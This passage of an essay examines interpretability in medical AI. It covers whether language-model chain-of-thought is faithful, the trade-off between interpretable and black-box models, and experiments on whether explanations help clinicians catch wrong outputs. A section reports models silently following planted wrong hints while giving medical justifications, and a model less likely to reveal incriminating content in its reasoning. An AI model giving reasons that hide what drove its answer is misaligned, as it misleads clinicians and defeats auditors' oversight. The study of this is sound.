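Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning, whereas an entry in a health record does. If an explanation highlights a patient's weight and glucose, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible reasons. Such explanations are easier to read, but they may still be unfaithful or incomplete. In the example above, lactate and blood pressure were meaningful inputs, but their Shapley values still misled the clinician.

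### The reasons a language model writes

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, often as a series of steps known as a chain of thought. The model produces these reasons in the same way as any other text, and they are not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer, even though they read like a person's account of their thinking.

Researchers can test this from the outside by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, three commercial models from 2025. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

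Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. They asked each model which clinical concepts had decided its answer, then removed those concepts from the question one by one. Removing a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. The share was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong.

These percentages probably make the explanations look less faithful than they are. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis from fever, low blood pressure and high lactate might make the same diagnosis without the fever, even though the fever was one of the reasons. Easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, which could also explain why correct answers more often stayed the same after a removal. Bolla and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the models took shortcuts and justified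 them afterwards, but the removal test cannot distinguish between the two.

The results of Afolabi and colleagues' other main test are harder to explain away. They added to each question a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others. Most of these explanations would have shown a clinician medical reasons for an answer that had come from the hint.

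Written reasons can also be unstable. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, the models usually gave the same answer, but on average only between 3% and 14% of the deciding concepts named in a pair of runs appeared in both. Some of the difference may come from wording, for example if one run lists "fever" and another lists "raised temperature".

All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and notes that the test by Afolabi and colleagues has no equivalent for free text. A therapy chatbot works entirely in free text. Outside medicine, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written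 reasoning, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Hospitals would have little reason to accept post hoc explanations if interpretable models were always as accurate as black-box models. The evidence on whether they are as accurate depends heavily on the type of data.

#### Tables of patient facts

Interpretable models are often almost as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are facts in a table, such as age, diagnoses and test results. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 American adults. Like the pneumonia project, they measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a true case above a non-case. The best black box scored 0.844, the explainable boosting machine 0.843 and logistic regression 0.841.

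The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this kind of survey had reported scores near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could match them only by including two facts that usually follow heart disease, a previous diagnosis of it and a chest scan. Removing both lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The study used self-reported past heart attacks, so it does not show how well the models would predict future ones.

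*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found a similar pattern across a wider set of 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial and the rest not specifically medical. The explainable boosting machine averaged 0.919 on the same measure, against 0.917 for each of two black boxes. Two interpretable models that were more compact scored 0.006 to 0.014 lower. The loss in performance from using an interpretable model therefore depends partly on how much people are expected to read. An auditor can work through dozens of curves in an afternoon, but a nurse beside a deteriorating patient needs something much shorter.

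The gap is larger for some medical tasks. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026), a transparent score for predicting falls in hospital reached 0.91 and a black box reached 0.94, so the black box ranked about three more pairs of patients correctly in every hundred. Markus and colleagues also found that the trade-off on health records varied by task. The gap between the neural network and logistic regression in the pneumonia project was larger still, though logistic regression is a very simple model.

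*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and reports that such broad comparisons are still scarce. It found that methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train, which burdens developers but makes no difference to patients.

#### Images and genetic sequences

Babic and colleagues expect larger losses for images and genetic sequences, which have thousands or millions of inputs that mean little individually. A doctor could inspect a formula with a weight for every pixel but would learn nothing useful from it.

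A concept bottleneck model scores an image for named concepts that people recognise, such as an irregular border on a mole, and then uses only those scores to reach a diagnosis. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that other information can leak into these scores. The score labelled "irregular border" may also reflect features unrelated to borders, in which case the diagnosis no longer rests on the reasons shown.

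*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested methods on several sets of images, including skin lesions, and found that for every method, accuracy rose as the explanations became less concise. Choosing the concepts was also difficult. When a language model proposed concepts for the skin images, its suggestions included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

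#### Conversation

A therapy chatbot has no close interpretable substitute to compare it with. A scripted program that picks from prewritten replies is easy to inspect, but it cannot respond to everything a person might type. Patients using it would get a narrower service, and a difference in accuracy scores would not measure that loss.

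## The argument that serious risk requires an interpretable system

Requiring every dangerous tool to be interpretable would cost accuracy on some tasks and keep some useful tools from patients, so the requirement needs a strong argument behind it. The usual argument goes like this:

1. A wrong output from the system can seriously harm a patient.
2. Someone must therefore be able to detect a wrong output and contest it.
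3. Detecting and contesting a wrong output requires seeing the system's reasons for it.
4. Nothing else protects patients as well.
5. So the system must be interpretable.

Premise 4 matters because a hospital might protect patients in some other way, such as testing a tool so thoroughly that few errors are left to catch.

### Serious harm and the need to catch errors

Premise 1 is true of the sepsis alert, the relapse sensor, the insulin pump and the chatbot. But it covers only how bad an error can be, not how often errors happen or how patients would fare without the tool. For example, a ward with no sepsis alert also misses cases of sepsis. The premise justifies taking care with a tool, but does not yet justify preferring one kind of model.

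Premise 2 is hard to reject, since no amount of testing removes every error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2021) gives an example from criminal justice. Glenn Rodriguez lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, warns that a typing error in such a score can keep someone in prison for extra years.

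The premise leaves open who has to catch the error, and when. It could be a physician before treatment starts, a patient who doubts a diagnosis, or an auditor who finds a pattern across a thousand cases. Each of these people needs different information, and some tools act before any of them could intervene.

### Catching an error without the reasons

People can often catch an error without knowing how the system reached its output. Someone checking a COMPAS score for typing errors has to see the answers that staff entered, then rerun the program with the correct answer to show that an error mattered. Neither step requires a formula that a person can follow, although both may require cooperation from the program's owner.

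A physician who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient and repeat the lactate test, and a person who doubts their glucose monitor can prick a finger. These checks compare the output with the patient's actual condition, so they work however complex the model is. They can also catch hardware faults, such as the one in Abbott's glucose sensors.

Premise 3 is more plausible when there is nothing yet to compare the output with. If a system warns that a patient will relapse in three weeks, a clinician who wants to question the warning today has to look at the reasons for it. Reasons also matter when the same error affects many outputs. Checking the pneumonia model's predictions one at a time would not have exposed the asthma rule, because asthmatic patients were dying less often.

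Even then, the need for reasons does not require an interpretable model, because a post hoc explanation also offers reasons, though not always faithful ones. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that if a second program explains a black box, users need grounds for believing the second program, which may be just as opaque. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding and help clinicians justify their decisions. Durán and Jongsma's objection does not apply to an interpretable model, because it needs no second program to explain it. Where premise 3 holds, it therefore gives some support to interpretable models over black boxes with post hoc explanations.

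### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argues against premise 4 by comparing black boxes with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it does. London holds that patients care more that something works than that their doctor knows how. Because a less accurate model puts patients' health at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless interpretability brings a compensating benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* but reject his conclusion.

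A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the disease less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. This difference does not apply if developers lock a model so that the same input always gives the same output. The paper's second point, which applies to every model, is that an algorithm's workings depend on the people who build it, whereas aspirin's are a fact of nature. A hospital can therefore ask for a model that its staff can interpret, but a doctor in 1950 could not have asked for a version of aspirin with a known mechanism.

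London's comparison also sets a standard that many AI tools have yet to meet. Doctors came to trust aspirin and lithium by seeing what happened to patients who took them. The evidence for a diagnostic model often covers only its accuracy, and an accurate model does not necessarily make patients better off.

A tool can detect an emergency well and still bring little benefit in practice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a neural network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers when it detected a cardiac arrest, without explaining why. On recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and sooner, though a larger share of its alarms were false. In a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than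 those without them. They seem to have largely ignored the alerts, and nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests that poor training, lack of trust, false alarms and the missing explanations could all have contributed. The trial did not test whether explanations would have helped.

### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma offer a more general defence of black boxes, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's result if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff who cannot follow its calculation may still be justified in believing that a dose is right if they have good evidence that dose-AI is reliable. Such evidence can come from:

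- comparing the program's results with known solutions and experimental data
- testing whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an accident of how its developers simplified the problem
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgment of experts.

This evidence can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly diagnoses more cases of serious cancer among patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still diagnoses more serious cancer among people living nearby, and some of them have surgery they do not need. The mistake is hard to notice because, once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. With an interpretable model, a reader could at least see that a patient's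 address raises the score and ask whether it still should.

Testing is also poor at detecting rare errors. If a tool makes no dangerous error in n independent test cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Finding no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly one in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases. Someone reading the model might spot the rule behind such an error before it harmed anyone.

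Some tests would also be unethical. The most direct test of whether asthmatic patients with pneumonia could safely go home would have been to send some of them home.

For Durán and Jongsma, doctors still have to deliberate before acting on a reliable algorithm's prediction. Suppose such an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are trying to put safety first, and knowing the baby's risk does not settle which of them is right.

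A black box can hinder that deliberation. Véliz and colleagues note that if a program recommends chemotherapy, the doctor and patient may be unable to tell whether it prioritized a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. But the ranking could still depend on values that nobody can see.

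### How Sepsis Watch earned trust without reasons

The Sepsis Watch team at Duke relied on similar kinds of evidence. Sendak and colleagues made no deliberate effort to explain the network's scores, partly because regulations promote standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause. They tested the model on local patients and ran it silently for three months before launch. Its first users were four clinical experts who had helped design it.

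The fact sheet for staff warns against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and tells staff to stop using it if colleagues raise concerns or its performance deteriorates. During the pilot, a committee of clinical and technical leaders met every month to deal with problems and discuss individual cases in which staff had failed to diagnose or treat sepsis properly.

Only about 20% of patients flagged at the high-risk threshold had sepsis or would develop it, so a physician who treated all of them would have been wrong in most cases. Sendak and colleagues think that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted over time. Nurses also added an unplanned check when they began reading a patient's chart before phoning a physician, so that they could answer questions.

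That habit lends some support to premise 3. Physicians wanted reasons before they treated a patient, and since the model gave none, the nurses had to find them in the chart. Sendak and colleagues accept this. They conclude that a model's outputs need no explanation but clinical decisions do, and that getting from an output to a decision takes significant labour. They add that tools which deal more directly with patients would need further measures to earn trust.

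The case shows that a hospital can supply reasons without an interpretable model if it pays skilled people to find them. The team did not report a comparison with an interpretable model, so it is unclear whether patients were as safe as they would have been with one.

### The case for choosing an interpretable model anyway

Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black-box models instead of replacing them with interpretable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. In a later talk, Rudin (2020) says the most compelling reason to replace them is that interpretable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions, and that people who understand a model can find its faults and end up with a more accurate one.

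If Rudin is right about accuracy, London's objection is much weaker, because preferring simpler models is dangerous only if they perform worse. The evidence often supports her claim for tables of patient data, though not on every task. It supports her claim less well for images and hardly at all for conversation.

According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin would allow a black box in a high-stakes decision only after someone has shown that no interpretable model can match its accuracy. Nobody can test every interpretable model, so in practice this has to mean a serious attempt to build one that matches it. Sendak and colleagues report that their network detected more sepsis cases early than the clinical scores and other machine learning methods they compared it with. That is good evidence for the network, but it does not meet Rudin's standard, because the team did not try to build the best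 interpretable model it could.

Hatherley and colleagues go further and argue that a less accurate interpretable model may sometimes be better for patients. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, which is more common when users find the system opaque. A simplified calculation shows how this could outweigh a loss of accuracy:

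cases caught = cases the model detects × share of those alerts that clinicians act on

Suppose 100 patients have a disease. A black box detects 90 of them, but clinicians act on only 60% of its alerts, so 54 patients benefit. An interpretable model detects 85. If clinicians act on 70% of its alerts, about 60 patients benefit. The interpretable model helps more patients than the black box as long as clinicians act on at least 64% of its alerts.

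The calculation leaves out wrong alerts. If an explanation makes clinicians more willing to follow all alerts, right or wrong, more patients may be treated correctly, but others may be treated needlessly. Better training might also lead clinicians to use the black box more, without any change to the model. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the interpretable model can be the better choice in some cases, and they accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits to medicine.

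### What a patient needs in order to object

Patients have their own interest in contesting a decision, because they live with the consequences. Ploug and Holm describe several reasons a patient might question a diagnosis that involved AI. Some want to be more certain before a major decision. Others are surprised by the diagnosis, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms received a different one. Some suspect that something has gone wrong, or that a company's commercial interests have influenced the advice.

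A patient surprised by a diagnosis wants to know why it is one disease and not another. Doctors usually make a diagnosis by comparing possible explanations of the patient's symptoms and choosing the best one, so they can say why they rejected the others. Most AI systems do not explicitly make that comparison. Even those that give reasons for a diagnosis often give none for ruling out the alternatives.

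A suspicious patient may need a way to challenge the decision as well as an explanation of it. Ploug and Holm conclude that a patient's grounds for a challenge rarely depend on the model's inner workings. More often, the patient needs to know who developed the tool, whether anyone has tested it for bias, and why the doctor chose to follow it. They suggest that some patients may have a right to a second opinion. That opinion should be independent of the first, because a doctor who relies on the same model may repeat its error.

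The patient's interest is therefore a good reason to accept premise 2, but it does little to support premise 3, because a hospital could install a fully readable model and still give patients no way to object.

### The charge of a double standard

Doctors often cannot explain their own judgments either. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors, who observe that people are frequently mistaken about their motives and reasoning and make up explanations afterwards. Durán and Jongsma cite the same work to argue that AI should not have to be more transparent than human decision-makers. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods. If a hospital accepts an experienced doctor's hunch, it seems inconsistent to reject a more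 accurate model because its outputs cannot be explained.

One answer is that a doctor's explanation is useful even if it is a poor record of what the doctor was thinking. A colleague can ask whether the doctor considered a drug reaction, and the doctor can think again and change the diagnosis. A risk model cannot reconsider its output in response to a question. A language model can respond, but its replies may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

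A flaw in a widely used model can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas one doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Véliz and colleagues' point about aspirin applies here too, since people can choose to build a model they can read but can't redesign a doctor's brain.

These answers justify asking more of a model than of a doctor. They do not show that the extra requirement has to be interpretability, because hospitals trust doctors on the basis of examinations, licences, supervision and past results as well as explanations. Those other grounds resemble the evidence that Durán and Jongsma want for algorithms. A hospital that treated doctors and models consistently would ask for evidence of good results in both cases, and for a person who will answer questions about the decision.

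### What the argument asks of a sepsis alert

A physician can review a sepsis alert before it takes effect, so staff can meet the requirement in premise 2. The physician needs to know what to check at the bedside, including recent vital signs, laboratory results and any missing data. A system can show that information even if its model is a black box. Sepsis Watch, for instance, showed each risk level alongside the patient facts that clinicians had chosen as most relevant.

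Interpretability offers much less protection to patients whose sepsis the model misses. When a score stays low, no alert appears and staff have nothing to contest. Epic's model missed many patients with sepsis in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, and a readable formula would not have prompted anyone to look at them. These patients depend on staff who keep looking for sepsis themselves, although interpretability could later help the hospital work out why the model missed them.

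Rudin's position has some force here because much of the data is tabular, and interpretable models often do well on such data. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor to compare its black box with the best interpretable model the vendor can build. If the interpretable model catches clearly fewer cases, London's objection applies and the hospital has good reason to choose the black box.

### What it asks of an insulin pump

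A closed-loop insulin pump delivers its doses without anyone reviewing them first. If each pump recalculates every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, and 100,000 pumps make 28.8 million. If one decision in a million were dangerously wrong, there would be about 29 dangerous errors a day, and no clinician could read 28.8 million explanations to find them.

For a pump, people have to catch errors at other times. Engineers looking for faults before release and investigators working after an injury have weeks to study the reasons behind a calculation. While the pump is running, a dose limit and an alarm can protect the wearer even if the model is a black box. If the pump has a fixed hourly limit, an engineer can state the most it could deliver in an hour without understanding the model. But the limit has to allow the large doses the wearer sometimes needs, so it will not stop every harmful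 dose.

Durán and Jongsma's defence of dose-AI, the imaginary chemotherapy program, does not carry over easily to an insulin pump, though the cases look similar. Durán and Jongsma insist that reliability alone does not justify acting on a result. Hospital staff can think about dose-AI's result before they give the drug, but a pump acts at once. Their account fits a pump only if the wearer and clinician deliberate earlier, when they agree on a glucose target and limits.

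In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. The distinction is reasonable because, without a reviewer, any error that the engineers miss and the limits do not stop will reach the patient, so the engineers have a greater need to inspect the model thoroughly. Interpretable alternatives also exist, since closed-loop pumps already run on control formulas that engineers designed. A company that wanted to replace such a formula with a black box would have to show that the black box controlled glucose better and was at least as safe.

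### The conclusion that survives

The argument supports a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which a developer can overcome with evidence, but it does not establish that every system able to cause serious harm must be interpretable. If an interpretable model does the tool's job about as well as a black box, the developer should use it, because it gives people an extra way to find errors. If no interpretable model comes close, the developer may use a black box, but should first show that it works for the patients who will depend on it and provide some other way to catch its errors or limit the harm they do.

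## Whether explanations help people catch a wrong output

The case for interpretable models depends on the assumption that people who can see a system's reasons will use them to find its errors. Researchers can test this by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice and comparing those who see reasons for it with those who do not.

### How far wrong advice misleads readers

Radiologists often follow wrong advice even when it comes with no reasons. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious mammograms looked. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists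 did little better, at 81% and 25%, and even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the same radiologists would have graded those 12 images without one. Some of the drop could have come from harder images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the number of readings in which the least experienced readers called the scan normal fell from 19 of 30 without the marks to 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers,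 so the very experienced readers' result is weak evidence that experience fully protects people.

### Agreement, accuracy and detection

An explanation can make clinicians agree with a system more often, make them more accurate when it is right, or help them reject its output when it is wrong. Researchers can easily confuse these effects, because more agreement with a mostly correct system raises overall accuracy by itself.

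Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. For simplicity, assume that clinicians decide correctly whenever they follow a right output or reject a wrong one, and never otherwise.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 85 |

In this invented example, the explanation raises accuracy by five percentage points, but clinicians catch fewer errors. More patients benefit overall, but those who receive a wrong output are worse off. Reporting only the bottom row would make the explanation look like a better safeguard against errors than it is.

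*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. In the study, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

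Some medical studies cannot measure error detection. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice. The result is useful to a clinic whose staff ignore correct advice, but it does not show whether they would notice incorrect advice.

### Heat maps and a biased model

The largest medical experiment discussed here directly tested the effect of wrong advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely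 it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

Participants first judged two cases without AI and were 73.0% accurate. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

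Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw the standard model's predictions without explanations and by 4.4 points when they saw them with explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two biased-model results, 2.3 points before rounding, was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit from explanations, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would not have offset the 11.3-point loss from the biased predictions.

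In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This is difficult with a heat map, because someone who sees colour over the lungs may reasonably feel reassured even if the model's output is wrong.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons also found little added value in heat maps. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons all went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The overall scores also do not show how accurate the surgeons were when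 the AI was wrong. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

### Reasons written by a language model

Written reasons might be easier to check than a heat map, because a clinician can compare each claim with the patient's scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One randomly chosen group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

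| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Share of radiologists who followed it when diagnosis and explanation were right | Share who followed it when both were wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 90.1% | 30.6% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first item | 87.7% | 80.0% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

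Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not with the plain answer, which came with hardly any explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with either the reasoning or the plain answer.

The higher accuracy in the step-by-step group must therefore have come largely from other causes. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its steps. Errors in that reasoning also did not seem to deter radiologists, who followed 94% of its correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained an error, compared with 81% for plain answers with a faulty explanation.

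Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was not significant when they looked only at cases in which the three formats were all correct or all incorrect, though this left fewer cases. All these results rest on very few errors, since GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 step-by-step cases and five of the plain ones, and the formats were not always wrong about the same patients.

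The ranked list did worst, even though it resembles the way doctors compare possible diagnoses and could in principle remind them of one they had overlooked. This is a problem for proposals to have AI systems offer several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that physicians may assume a list of five diagnoses is complete and stop considering others. They did not test this explanation, and the list differed from the other formats in more than one way.

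In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) object to showing users a language model's reasoning at all. They argue that it makes the model look like a capable thinker whose judgment deserves deference, although the text may not match the process that produced the answer. They would discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their argument is conceptual, and the radiology results give it only mixed support. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw a plain answer.

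### Explanations of one X-ray or of the whole model

The scope of an explanation can also affect how people respond. Prinster and colleagues (2024) studied radiologists reading chest X-rays and compared local explanations, which pointed to features of the X-ray in question, with global explanations, which used typical examples (prototypes). Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, report that radiologists who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's recommendations.

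If the radiologists were simply agreeing more with advice that was usually right, they would be both more receptive to it and more accurate. Better judgment could also explain the two findings, but they do not establish that local explanations help people catch errors. Kraft and colleagues add that the radiologists were largely unaware of the influence, so a hospital cannot find out how an explanation affects its staff just by asking whether they find it helpful.

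### A sound dose with faulty reasons

Most of these experiments test whether a good explanation can protect people from a bad output. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, also attached bad explanations to the AI's usual advice. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a clinician decides whether to use them.

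Eight clinicians, four of them junior, chose doses for the same 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's dose in the second, and saw the dose with its explanation in the third. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and the clinicians may have benefited from seeing the same cases again. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49 on a ten-point scale, so explanations made them more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

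For ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the explanation so that it credited the wrong inputs with the wrong effects, without changing the AI's dose or warning the clinicians. The benefit of the explanation shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

He and colleagues found that clinicians benefited less from good dosing advice when the explanation for it was unfaithful, which suggests that the clinicians were paying attention to the reasons. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so part of the decline could be a sensible loss of confidence in a dose whose reasons made no medical sense. They did not test whether an explanation would help clinicians catch a dangerous dose.

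The systems that Jabbour, Spitzer and He tested were all black boxes with post hoc explanations. Their results are evidence against the idea that adding such explanations is enough to protect patients, but they are weaker evidence about interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation could still fail to help a clinician who has no time to read it or is inclined to accept the model's output. The researchers who noticed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project were studying a model before anyone used it, which is a very different task from judging one output at the bedside.

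### Warnings, first impressions and withheld predictions

A warning is easier to produce than an explanation and can be used with any model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, a task people could do well without help. An AI system advised them on 60 pictures and made systematic errors, and they then classified 25 more on their own.

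In the first experiment, 175 university students were less likely to follow the AI's errors when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. In the second experiment, a general warning about error and bias also helped, and it made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. But in the third experiment, people with AI advice made more errors than people without it, even when they were warned. The task was much simpler than diagnosing a patient, and the disease was fictitious, so participants had no clinical experience of it.

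Training may not be enough either. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works.

Another approach is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two and look again where they differ. Kraft and colleagues tested the timing of AI help with eight professionals who score sleep recordings for arousals, the brief disruptions that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. The professionals had some help from the start and got some only after they had scored the recording themselves.

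Help with explanations worked best as a later check, when performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with black-box help. Checking later also took longer, and most participants preferred having help from the start. The explained version was still a neural network with post hoc explanations, and it also displayed the model's confidence, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Kraft and colleagues also judged performance partly against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so agreeing with the AI would raise a participant's score.

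Recording a first judgment does not always prevent errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 students and qualified radiographers each read three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They gave their own view, then saw a heat map, then the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

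Rainey and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so their study cannot show whether seeing it second offered some protection against wrong outputs. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* has the same limitation. Ten trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then again with AI, and they changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. That low rate is compatible with independent thinking, but the trainees might have behaved much the same if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

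There is better evidence for cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that users must deliberate before they accept its advice. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces reliance on wrong advice but requires more effort from users. That extra effort may be practical for a specialist reviewing a scan but not for a nurse handling dozens of alerts.

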